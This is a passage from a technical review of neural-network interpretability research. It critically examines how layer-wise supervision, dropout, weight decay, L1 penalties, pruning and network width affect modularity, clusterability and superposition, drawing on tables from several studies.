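where L_ℓ is the error of the prediction from layer ℓ. The earlier layers together have a quarter of the weight of the last one. Kerce describes this as an architectural intervention, but the network itself stays the same, so it counts here as a change of objective.

The motivation is that transformers often compensate for damage. If a researcher removes one attention head (one of several units in an attention layer that each gather information from other positions), other parts can take over its function, which hides what the head did. Making every layer useful by itself might discourage this compensation.

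Kerce removed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The tests covered capitalization, the gender of pronouns, and Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require general knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Cases | Every layer supervised | Last layer only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
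| Gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The claim that supervising every layer makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger is based on these ratios. The design is strong because it changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, but the measurements are much weaker.

The ratio of 23 means very little, because dividing by a number that may be zero can give almost any ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the Winograd effect includes zero in both the supervised model (−0.38% to 3.12%) and the control (−0.12% to 0.23%). The effect does vary more between sentences in the supervised model (standard deviation 6.32%) than in the control (0.63%). This suggests that removing the heads disturbs the supervised model more, but not that it removes one function and spares the rest.

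The evidence on capitalization comes from only eight cases, and the preprint reports the effect inconsistently. A heatmap gives −2.7% and −0.7% instead of −11.4% and −2.1%, which would make the ratio about 4. In the same heatmap, removing the heads linked to capitalization lowers the control's gender score by 3.3%, a larger effect than any on gender in the supervised model. So the control isn't always less affected by removing heads, and some of its functions may be in different heads.

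That possibility matters because the tests use the same head numbers in both models, and heads with the same number may do different things in two separately trained networks. If Kerce chose the heads by their behaviour in the supervised model, the comparison would favour that model. A fairer test would identify the most important heads for each task separately in each model, and repeat the training from several random seeds. The preprint reports no repeated runs.

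The best-supported difference between the models is how early their predictions stabilize. Among 10,000 predictions, 26% were stable in the first two layers of the supervised model, compared with 5% in the control. This shows that the objective reorganized the computation, although the extra losses directly reward early predictions. Both models have only six layers and use some non-standard parts, including a copy of the token embeddings that later layers cannot change. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in an ordinary large transformer.

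Training can also encourage modules more directly. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons in standard architectures compete for inputs during training. The resulting modules specialize in certain classes, while accuracy stays close to normal. The evidence for this specialization is that the modules' activity correlates with those classes, which is weaker than showing that ablating a module impairs one class and spares the others. Still, the result also suggests that an architecture may be able to form modules even if it doesn't normally do so.

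### Several tasks and changing goals

Training on several tasks might encourage modularity if the tasks share parts. Kashtan and Alon proposed a version of this idea in 2005, using simulated evolution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains that modular structure can emerge if the goal keeps changing but each new goal consists of the same sub-problems.

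For example, the goal might first be to check whether *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*, and later to check whether at least one pair differs. A circuit with a separate part for each pair needs to change only its last step, while one that mixes all four inputs may have to change throughout. Changing goals therefore favor modular circuits because they adapt quickly, whereas a constant goal favors any circuit that gives the right answer.

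Other simulations limit how far this generalizes. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) kept the goals fixed and found that mutations that add random numbers to connection weights rarely lead to modularity. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, although not at random, so the result is relevant to neural networks. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Clune and colleagues in which networks had to recognize objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. Although the task divides neatly, selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks. Modules evolved only after the researchers added a penalty for connections.

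Changing goals do not always increase modularity. In the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target alternated over time, but modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. It also did not increase in a variant where only half of the genes affected fitness in the contest between host and parasite.

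In all these simulations, the goal stayed fixed for a while and then switched, but a neural network is usually trained on a mixture of tasks in every batch. Adapting quickly has no particular benefit there, so the advantage of modular circuits under changing goals may not apply. Language models are trained on many tasks with shared parts, since the same knowledge of grammar helps to predict text about cooking and about law. If shared parts alone produced monosemantic units, those units should be common in language models, but they seem rare.

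Networks trained on several tasks at once give mixed results. The networks that computed 512 polynomials from shared terms were strongly clusterable. In Saha and colleagues' multitask networks, two unrelated tasks had fairly separate subspaces but no separate groups of units.

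## What do dropout, weight decay and sparsity penalties do?

Two networks with the same architecture, data and objective can still differ in regularization. Besides dropout and weight decay (also called L2 regularization), researchers use L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to or near zero. Some also prune the network, usually late in training. In small networks, each of these methods can change modularity scores greatly, and the same setting can raise the score of one architecture while lowering that of another.

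### Three architectures under the same penalties

Filan and colleagues ran nearly the same experiments on fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and a version of VGG-16. They trained the first two on the digit and clothing datasets and the VGG on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained five networks for each setting and dataset. After ordinary training, they trained each network further while gradually removing 90% of its weights.

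The table gives scores before and after this pruning. For the two smaller designs, the n-cut and the gap are averages over the two datasets. A low n-cut and a large positive gap both indicate modularity. "Beat" counts the networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies.

| Network | Regularization | n-cut before | Gap before | Beat before | n-cut after | Gap after | Beat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
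| Fully connected | None | 9.95 | 0.17 | 10 of 10 | 8.78 | 0.32 | 10 of 10 |
| | Dropout | 9.83 | 0.34 | 10 of 10 | 8.23 | 0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| | L1 | 8.74 | −1.88 | 0 of 10 | 10.00 | −6.35 | 0 of 10 |
| | Weight decay | 9.55 | −0.27 | 1 of 10 | 8.43 | 0.24 | 6 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | None | 10.67 | 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 10.42 | −0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| | Dropout | 10.65 | 0.02 | 2 of 10 | 10.12 | −0.11 | 0 of 10 |
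| | L1 | 10.15 | −3.75 | 0 of 10 | 9.80 | −3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| | Weight decay | 8.68 | 1.74 | 10 of 10 | 10.60 | −0.73 | 0 of 10 |
| VGG | None | 8.19 | −4.37 | 0 of 5 | 8.13 | −4.53 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout | 8.84 | −0.56 | 0 of 5 | 6.34 | 1.64 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1 | 5.29 | −3.22 | 0 of 5 | 4.70 | −3.96 | 0 of 5 |
| | Weight decay | 8.55 | −6.44 | 0 of 5 | 8.70 | −6.97 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout and weight decay | 8.36 | −0.11 | 1 of 5 | 6.14 | 1.86 | 4 of 5 |

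No regularizer has the same effect in every setting. Dropout doubled the gap in the fully connected networks before pruning and tripled it after, but hardly changed it in the small convolutional networks before pruning. However, the dropout rates differed. At each step, the fully connected networks lost half their units, while the small convolutional networks lost a quarter of the units in their convolutional layers and half in their fully connected layer.

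Before pruning, weight decay lowered the gap of the fully connected networks and raised that of the small convolutional ones, which is why it reversed their ranking. Subtracting the convolutional gap from the fully connected gap gives the apparent effect of architecture under each recipe (calculated before rounding):

| Fully connected gap minus convolutional gap | None | Dropout | L1 | Weight decay |
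|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.87 | −2.01 |
| After pruning | 0.70 | 1.07 | −2.39 | 0.97 |

Even the reversal is unstable. After pruning, weight decay no longer makes the convolutional networks the more clusterable ones, but L1 does.

Filan and colleagues describe the effects of L1 and L2 as irregular and offer no mechanism for the reversal. Another of their results suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation. In fully connected networks trained on the 512 polynomials, weight decay raised the gap before pruning from 0.38 to 1.75. So weight decay can raise or lower the gap in the same kind of network, depending on the task. The polynomial networks also used a different loss function, and a penalty of the same size can have a larger effect with one loss than with another. Weight decay tripled their test error, from 0.046 to 0.140, whereas accuracy on digits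 stayed at 98%.

### Choices that affect the table

Filan and colleagues retrained fully connected networks in which a few disconnected neurons had produced an n-cut near zero, so the weight-decay rows omit the original versions. This makes sense for describing most of each network, but it also selects networks by their result. If one of the five networks trained on digits had kept an n-cut of zero, the group's average would have been about 7.7 instead of 9.6, and weight decay would have seemed to make these networks much more clusterable.

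In the L1 rows, the fully connected digit networks had an n-cut of 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. This large negative gap may arise because shuffling breaks up the network, so it probably isn't evidence that L1 prevents groups from forming. L1 leaves a few strong links among many weak ones. Shuffling scatters the strong links at random, and some of them form small groups that are easy to cut off from the rest of the network. A working network can't have many such groups, because a strong link is useful only if other links carry its signal to the output.

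Uneven weights may also explain much of the VGG's response to dropout. Before pruning, dropout raised its gap from −4.37 to −0.56, but only because the shuffled copies' average n-cut rose from 3.82 to 8.28. The trained networks' own n-cut got worse, from 8.19 to 8.84. The evidence that dropout increases modularity is better after pruning, where dropout lowered the trained networks' n-cut from 8.13 to 6.34 and they had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies.

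Pruning greatly lowers the absolute n-cut even in networks that have learned nothing. In fully connected networks that failed to learn random labels for 60,000 random images, pruning reduced the n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, and the shuffled copies scored almost exactly the same, 9.33. On real digits, pruning reduced the n-cut by 1.14, only slightly more than the 0.95 in these networks. Most of a pruned network's extra absolute clusterability may thus come from the missing weights alone.

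But pruning did more than this in networks trained with dropout. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights of these networks, the n-cuts were much lower than when they shuffled all the weights. So the pattern of remaining links was clusterable regardless of their strengths.

### Separate functions or spare copies?

Lange and colleagues used measures of unit activity, instead of weights, to study regularization. They trained 270 fully connected networks on handwritten digits, nine at each of 30 settings. Nine settings varied only weight decay. The others added a little weight decay and varied either L1 (seven settings) or dropout (fourteen settings, from 5% to 70% of units). They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, all of which had extremely strong regularization.

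They had written down four predictions, and all four turned out to be wrong to some degree:

| What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|
| Dropout would lower modularity by spreading each function over many units | Dropout raised the modularity score Q more than weight decay or L1 did |
| Weight decay would make little difference, because rotating the weights doesn't change the sum of their squares | Weight decay raised Q |
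| L1 would raise modularity by thinning out the links between groups | The effect was surprisingly weak and resembled that of weight decay |
| The eight ways of measuring similarity between units would give consistent results | The trends depended on the measure |

The increase from dropout was clearest in the "upstream" measures, which group units by how they respond to inputs, and was stronger in the first hidden layer than in the second. L1 and weight decay left similar proportions of weights very close to zero, so the L1 networks weren't much sparser than the weight decay networks, which may explain why the two penalties had similar effects.

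Q can rise because the units form more groups or because the contrast between groups grows. Dropout hardly changed the number of groups, so Lange and colleagues concluded that it had increased the contrast. They suggest that units in a group become near-copies of one another, so that if dropout removes one, another still supplies the same information to the next layer. They add that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

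Dropout favors copies of a unit because they reduce the noise that dropout adds. Suppose the next layer needs a signal of strength 1 and a single unit supplies it. Dropout removes that unit half the time and doubles its output the rest of the time, to keep the average at 1. The next layer therefore receives 0 or 2, a signal with variance 1. If *n* identical units each supply 1/*n* of the signal and dropout removes them independently, the variance falls to 1/*n*.

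Weight penalties don't reward copying the way dropout does. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight *v* and one outgoing weight *w*, both positive, and their product must be 1. Under weight decay, the smallest possible penalty, v² + w², is 2. With *n* copies, each needs a product of only 1/*n* and adds 2/*n* to the penalty, so the total is still 2. Under L1, the smallest possible penalty, v + w, is also 2 for one unit, but it rises to 2√n with *n* copies. In this simple case, dropout encourages copies, weight decay is neutral and L1 discourages them. That fits with dropout having the largest effect on Q, but it doesn't explain why weight decay raised Q at all.

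An invented layer of 64 units shows how much copying can do to the score. The units form four equal groups. At first, two units in the same group have a similarity of 0.4 and two units in different groups a similarity of 0.2. Each unit has 15 partners in its own group and 48 outside it, so

Q = (15 × 0.4)/(15 × 0.4 + 48 × 0.2) − 1/4 = 0.13

If the units in each group become near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9, Q rises to 0.33. The layer still has the same four groups, and the similarity between them hasn't changed. An architecture usually trained with dropout could therefore score higher even if its functions were no easier to separate.

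The evidence for copying is good but indirect. Lange and colleagues found that the contrast between groups increased while the number of groups stayed stable, as copying would predict. They did not merge the near-copies and recalculate Q, or ablate one unit at a time to see whether others took over. If merging removed the increase in Q, their explanation would be much better supported.

They suggest that redundancy may also explain why dropout raised the clusterability of weights in Filan and colleagues' networks. This is plausible because near-copies tend to have similar links, but it would also need to explain why dropout barely affected the small convolutional networks. Perhaps their channels don't become copies, the lower dropout rate was too weak, or a graph that sums nine weights into one link hides the change.

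Dropout can also reduce clusterability by hindering learning. Networks without dropout completely memorized the 3,000 random images, but networks with dropout averaged 21% training accuracy. With dropout, the average gap after pruning was 0.16 instead of 0.41, and six of the ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, compared with all ten without it. So dropout does not add a fixed amount of modularity to every network.

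Other kinds of noise might even make units more polysemantic. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that noise in neurons' activity, or regularization that favours sparsity, can produce polysemantic units incidentally. The usual explanation, that the network has more features than units, isn't needed in these cases. This is consistent with the results for dropout, because a group of near-copies can be clearly distinct from other groups while every unit in it responds to the same mixture of features. That would mean a high Q and no monosemantic units.

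### Penalties that favour zeros

Shi and colleagues asked whether sparsity penalties make a network devote separate weights to separate tasks. Their fully connected networks received two binary numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to output *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) at once. The penalty on each weight was its absolute value raised to a power γ, where γ = 1 gives L1 and γ = 2 gives L2. They also tried γ = 0.5, which pushes small weights toward zero more strongly than L1 does.

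Silencing the weights one at a time also gave them a score for specialization. If p_r is the share of a weight's total effect on the outputs that falls on task *r*, its specialization among five tasks is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects one task has z = 1, one that affects two tasks equally has z = 0.375, and one that affects all five equally has z = 0. The score M is the average of z, with more influential weights counting for more. The average includes only weights in the top quarter for at least one task. If a weight is outside the top quarter for a task, its effect on that task counts as zero.

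The L1 penalty raised M substantially, mainly in the deeper layers. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median M over 30 networks was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.48, 0.88 and 0.87 at the strengths that Shi and colleagues label 1, 5 and 10. The block nearest the input stayed much less specialized. The penalty also made the task-specific subnetworks smaller. The result is well controlled because the architecture, data and tasks were the same at every strength, and M depends on what the weights do as well as how they are arranged.

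Their proposed mechanism relies on the fact that L1 can hold a weight at exactly zero. Suppose the error alone would be lowest with the weight at some positive value *a*, and the training loss is ½(w − a)² plus the penalty. With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, the best weight is a − λ, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ. With an L2 penalty of λw², it is a/(1 + 2λ), which is never exactly zero. At λ = 0.2:

| Best weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
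|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

An L1 penalty removes weights that help only a little, while an L2 penalty shrinks them. If a weight is very useful for one task and slightly useful for four others, L1 could remove the weights elsewhere in the network that carry its small contributions to those four, leaving the tasks more separate.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model, where L1 picks out the right inputs for each task if, among other conditions, the useful inputs aren't too strongly correlated with the useless ones. To extend the result to a trained network, they assume that the network behaves almost linearly around its final weights and that the penalty has the same effect there as in the linear model. They present the argument as conditional. The experiments fit it but don't test its conditions. One such test would be to change the correlations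 between features and check whether specialization disappears when the theory predicts it will.

The comparison of penalties is also less clear than the comparison of strengths. At the strength labelled 5, γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 gave smaller subnetworks that kept more of their task's accuracy, and higher M in the deeper layers, than γ = 2. But penalties with the same labelled strength don't shrink weights equally. For a weight of 0.05, the slope of the penalty, which determines how hard training pulls the weight towards zero, is 2.2 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.1 for γ = 2. L2 (γ = 2) may have had less effect partly because it pulled weights towards zero less strongly. Choosing strengths that give the three networks equal accuracy, or equal total shrinkage, would help to separate the effect of a penalty's form from the effect of how strongly it shrinks weights.

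One test suggests that networks can learn separable functions without a penalty. Shi and colleagues extracted the subnetworks for addition and multiplication from a trained network and fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to compute (*a* + *b*) × *a*. Without retraining, the combination recovered much of the original network's accuracy on *a*(*a* + *b*). This also worked in unpenalized networks, although their subnetworks were larger and more diffuse.

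The same study includes a small transformer with two attention layers, whose task-specific subnetworks did better on their own tasks than on the others. This shows that such subnetworks can exist in a small transformer. All 23 transformers in the analysis had an L1 sparsity penalty of the same strength, and Shi and colleagues report no transformer without one, so it is unknown whether the penalty contributed to the result.

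L1 also seems to have nearly opposite effects on two sets of small fully connected networks. It made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers far less clusterable than their shuffled copies, but it made the multitask networks' weights more specialized. Part of the disagreement may come from the shuffled copies splitting into disconnected pieces, and part from the tasks, since L1 left the networks trained on polynomials more clusterable than their copies. The measures also differ. Each weight can serve a single task without the weights forming groups that have few links between them, so a sparsity penalty might increase functional modularity without increasing structural modularity.

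### A threshold for weight decay in vision transformers

For vision transformers, the most relevant evidence comes from *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a study of 64 small models (ViT-Tiny) trained on traffic signs with varied hyperparameters. Weight decay affected the behaviour of SAEs more than any other setting. In further runs that varied weight decay with the other settings matched, the SAEs repeatedly used the same small set of directions when weight decay was below roughly 0.01, and a diverse range of features when it was higher.

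Among the 64 models, those with more monosemantic SAE directions and fewer dead ones (directions that never activate) also tended to keep more of their accuracy when the SAE's output replaced a deep layer's activations. The proposed explanation is that weight decay changes how features are arranged in the activations, and that this arrangement determines whether an SAE can recover them.

The matched runs are good evidence that weight decay causes the change in the SAEs, but weaker evidence about the networks themselves. The features of a network trained with little weight decay may really be more entangled, or they may be equally separate but arranged in a way that this kind of SAE handles badly, for example because a few directions have very large activity and dominate the reconstruction. A test without SAEs, such as ablating the subspace for a sign's colour and checking whether the network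 still recognizes the sign's shape, could help distinguish these two explanations.

An SAE is itself a network with its own regularization. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that an L2 penalty on the weights of SAEs trained on handwritten digits produced a core of features that closely matched between runs. Combined with two common constraints, on the SAE's initialization and on the length of its output directions, the penalty greatly increased consistency across random seeds. A study of how a model's regularization affects its features therefore has to keep the SAE's regularization fixed to separate the two effects.

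The figure of 0.01 shouldn't be carried over to other architectures. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) varied weight decay in two small convolutional networks, VGG9 and ResNet9, and in a small vision transformer. It studied neural collapse rather than modularity. Neural collapse is a state late in training in which the activity for all images of a class converges on a single point. In preliminary experiments, the transformer was much more sensitive to weight decay than the convolutional networks, and its accuracy fell quickly when weight decay was too strong. The same coefficient could therefore regularize a convolutional network gently and a transformer severely.

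Even within one architecture, comparing weight decay coefficients across studies can be misleading, because the same value can have different effects under different optimizers. The neural collapse experiments, for example, compare Adam, which adds the penalty to the gradient before rescaling it for each weight, with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly in a separate step.

The formula for the penalty matters too. Shi and colleagues average the penalty over all the weights in a matrix instead of summing it. Their label 5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in training, but a matrix between two layers of 300 units has 90,000 weights, so each weight's share of the coefficient is only about 0.00001. Filan and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00005. If their penalty is a plain sum, as is usual, it is several times stronger per weight, despite the much smaller coefficient. The loss functions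 also differ, so this comparison is rough.

### Training for modularity directly

Regularization can also target modularity directly. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues from spectral clustering to the training loss. These eigenvalues are small when a graph divides easily. Calculating them was slow, so they tried this only on small fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using images of digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

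| Penalty on eigenvalues | Pruned | n-cut | Gap | Beat all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 0.02 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | −0.79 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 0.32 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut before and after pruning. Before pruning, however, it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies more, so the networks became less clusterable in relative terms. Relative clusterability improved only after pruning, when the penalty also reduced accuracy by nearly four points. Filan and colleagues say the method makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms with little loss of accuracy, which somewhat overstates these results.

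A method that takes less compute worked better. It assigns each neuron a random tag before training, then weakens the links between neurons with different tags and strengthens the links between neurons with the same tag. The groups remained after normal training. In fully connected networks trained on digits and clothing, the average gap was 1.31 before pruning and 3.13 after, compared with 0.17 and 0.32 for ordinary starting weights. The method did not reduce accuracy.

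The method had much less effect on the small convolutional networks. All ten beat their shuffled copies before pruning, but by an average of only 0.11, and none did after pruning. These networks got a weaker version of the treatment, so the result doesn't show that convolutional networks resist modularity. Relative to where they started, the changes made links within a tag 7.7 times as strong as links between tags in the fully connected networks, but only 3.5 times as strong in the convolutional networks.

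These results show that a network's final clusterability can depend heavily on its starting weights, which researchers seldom consider part of the training setup when they compare architectures. It is unclear whether each planted group took on its own function. The tags were random and unrelated to the task, and Filan and colleagues didn't ablate the groups to find out.

### How large are these effects beside the gaps between architectures?

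The n-cut allows a rough comparison between the effects of regularization and architecture, because Filan and colleagues computed it with 12 groups both in their regularization experiments and for six ImageNet models with different architectures. The result of the comparison depends on whether one uses the relative or the absolute score.

| Change or spread | In the gap | In the n-cut |
|---|---|---|
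| Six ImageNet models, highest minus lowest | 0.58 | 4.99 |
| Dropout, pruned fully connected networks | +0.64 | −0.55 |
| Weight decay, unpruned small convolutional networks | +1.73 | −1.99 |
| Dropout, unpruned VGG | +3.81 | +0.66 |
| Dropout, pruned VGG | +6.17 | −1.79 |
| L1, unpruned VGG | +1.15 | −2.90 |

Each of these changes in regularization moves the score by more than the entire spread among the six ImageNet models in relative terms, but by less in absolute terms. Much of the absolute spread probably reflects depth, and the large changes in the VGG's gap come partly or mostly from its shuffled copies. The comparison therefore shows that regularization could easily make two architectures' gaps differ by half a point, but not how much of any particular difference comes from regularization.

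The ImageNet models were also far larger than the networks in the first two regularization experiments, and the VGG experiments used a small dataset. The same penalty might have a weaker or stronger effect in a model trained on millions of photographs.

Most of the other measures cannot be compared this way, because Q, M and the behaviour of SAEs in ViT-Tiny share no scale with one another or with the n-cut. On Dreyer and colleagues' clarity score, the matched VGG-13 and ResNet-50 differed by 5.3 points, and repeated runs of ResNet-50 alone varied by up to 3.4 points. A single pair of runs could reveal an effect of dropout on clarity only if that effect were considerably larger than 3.4 points.

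Bau and colleagues found that removing dropout from AlexNet left it with fewer object detectors and more texture detectors, so regularization can matter in a convolutional network of realistic size. Their score counts matching concepts, so a change in it can't be converted into a change in clusterability or in the separation of functions. The evidence for language models is even weaker, because none of these experiments compares how separate the features are in large language models trained with and without dropout, or at several levels of weight decay. The results from small networks give good reason to suspect that regularization contributes to the apparent difference between image classifiers and language models, but they don't provide an estimate of how much.

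## Do size and length of training change modularity?

Two networks with the same data, objective and regularization can still differ in size and training length. Researchers often call both differences "scale". The word covers at least five quantities, which tend to change together but don't necessarily affect modularity in the same way.

### Five quantities called scale

Width is the number of units in a layer, such as the channels of a convolutional layer, or the number of dimensions in a transformer's residual stream. Depth is the number of layers. The parameter count depends on both. In a transformer, it is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so doubling the depth doubles it and doubling the width quadruples it.

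Parameter count is a poor guide to width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, estimate that parameter count in the Chinchilla family of language models grew as width to the power 2.52, since the wider models were also deeper. By that estimate, a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide. They add that developers seem to have increased mainly depth between 70 and 700 billion parameters.

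The other two quantities are the amount of data and the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of examples. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained the same small vision transformer for 300 passes over each of two datasets. One was ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in batches of 2,048, and the other had 77,060 images in batches of 512. That works out at about 188,000 steps for ImageNet and 45,000 for the smaller set. The ImageNet network therefore had nearly 17 times as many different images and about four times as many steps.

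Width and depth are fixed before training, so strictly speaking they are part of the architecture. But convolutional and attention networks can both be narrow or wide, so a comparison of how well the two separate features has to treat size as a confound.

### Why width should matter

If a network has more useful features than units, some features must share units or go unrepresented. A wider layer has more units, so its features should need to share less. Elhage and colleagues made this argument precise with the toy model they used for their pentagon of five features.

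The toy network receives *n* features, x₁ to xₙ, compresses them into *m* numbers and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature *i*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the data with two terms: a sparsity S, which is the probability that a feature is absent from an input, and an importance aᵢ for each feature. Training minimizes the average of

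Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

so a mistake on an important feature costs more.

Suppose there are four equally important features (aᵢ = 1), each of which is independently 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. If the network drops a feature and always guesses its average, 0.05, that feature adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the expected loss. The network can instead let two features share one dimension as opposite directions, like *f*₁ and *f*₂ in the earlier two-feature example. Both outputs are then wrong when both features are present and correct otherwise, so the pair adds only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

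| Width | Cost if no features share a dimension | Cost if features share where necessary | Features that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0475 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At widths 2 and 3, having features share dimensions raises the loss much less than dropping features does. Each added dimension lets one pair of features separate, and at width 4 no features overlap.

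Whether two features should share a dimension depends on their sparsity and importance. If each feature is present half the time, dropping a feature adds 0.25 to the loss and putting two features in one dimension adds 0.5, so a network of width 2 has a lower loss if it keeps two features and drops the others. Dropping a feature can also be better if it is unimportant. If features are again present 5% of the time, and the two in a pair have importance 1 and *a*, sharing adds (1 + a) × 0.0025 to the loss and dropping the less important one adds a × 0.0475, so sharing is better only if *a* is above about 0.06. Both effects appear in Elhage and colleagues' network of five features and two dimensions, which at 80% sparsity represents the four most important features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth.

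The argument concerns overlap between feature directions. It doesn't predict monosemantic units, because the toy network's middle layer has no privileged basis. Extra width lets features overlap less, but something else, such as a ReLU, has to align them with units.

### Wider networks can also take on more features

Overlap falls steadily as a network widens, as the four-feature example suggests, but only if the network already represents every feature. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy networks of many widths on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at a time. All features were equally important and, in the main experiments, equally common.

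Narrow networks represented some features well and gave the others directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As width increased, more features gained a direction, until every feature had one. Guo and colleagues call the width at which this happens the critical width, and find that it grows as

m* ~ E × ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features, up to a constant factor. For their network the expression equals about 265. With 100 active features instead of 50 it would be about 460, so data in which more is going on at once require a wider network.

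The number of represented features per dimension rose up to roughly the critical width and fell after it. Below that width, a wider network used its extra room for additional features and packed them more tightly. Above it there were no features left to add, and the overlaps shrank. The mean squared overlap between *r* equally long directions in *m* dimensions can't be lower than

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

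which is close to 1/m if there are many more features than dimensions. Doubling the width then halves the mean squared overlap, but overlap reaches zero only when there are as many dimensions as features.

So the same change in width could raise or lower superposition, depending on whether the network is above or below the critical width. When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, the critical width rose, because the rarest features were usually the last to gain a direction. Text contains a long tail of rare words and facts, which may keep even a very wide language model from representing everything.

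Real language models show the predicted trend in their last weight matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues treated these rows as feature directions in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/width. If width grows with parameter count as it does in Chinchilla, a model with ten times as many weights would have about 40% as much overlap.

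Randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/width, so the trend doesn't show that training arranged the tokens' directions carefully. And tokens are only a convenient stand-in for the features a model computes in its middle layers. But the result makes it likely that a wide language model has less interference between tokens than a narrow one of the same design.

### Weight decay and features that occur together

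Width alone doesn't determine the amount of superposition. Liu and colleagues could control it with weight decay in toy networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. With weak or negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's direction towards length 1, they represented nearly all features, in overlapping directions. The method worked for a variety of feature frequencies.

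Based on this, Liu and colleagues conjecture that weight decay suppresses superposition in language models as well. Language models have strong superposition without negative weight decay, and they did not study why.

Their features occur independently of one another, unlike words. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of toy network on real text. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the", appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. Overlap between features can help with such data. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the network can use the presence of one as evidence for the other, and it needs less room to store both.

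In one extreme case, the network recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames quite well from real passages, but almost completely failed when one of these words was the only word in the input. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contained it.

This use of overlap was most prominent in narrow networks and in networks with weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Their explanation is that giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000. Relying only on the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence requires a sum of about 200, so weight decay, which penalises squared weights, strongly favours it.

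Weight decay thus seems to reduce overlap in one study and encourage it in the other. The data could explain this difference. When features are independent, the most efficient way to shrink the weights is to drop features, but when features occur together, the network can keep many of them with small weights by letting them share directions. The effect of weight decay may therefore depend on both the width and the data, and a comparison that changes weight decay, width and data together can't show which was responsible.

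Helpful overlap probably reduces modularity. If a network recognizes "Beatles" partly from the names around it, an edit that removes a surname will also weaken its recognition of "Beatles". This is an inference from how the network reconstructs these words, because Prieto and colleagues did not test such an edit on them.

Different features also separate at different widths. As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the features for the months of the year became nearly perpendicular to each other, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Whether a network of that width appears to separate its features therefore depends on which features a researcher tests.

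### Nine vision models of different sizes

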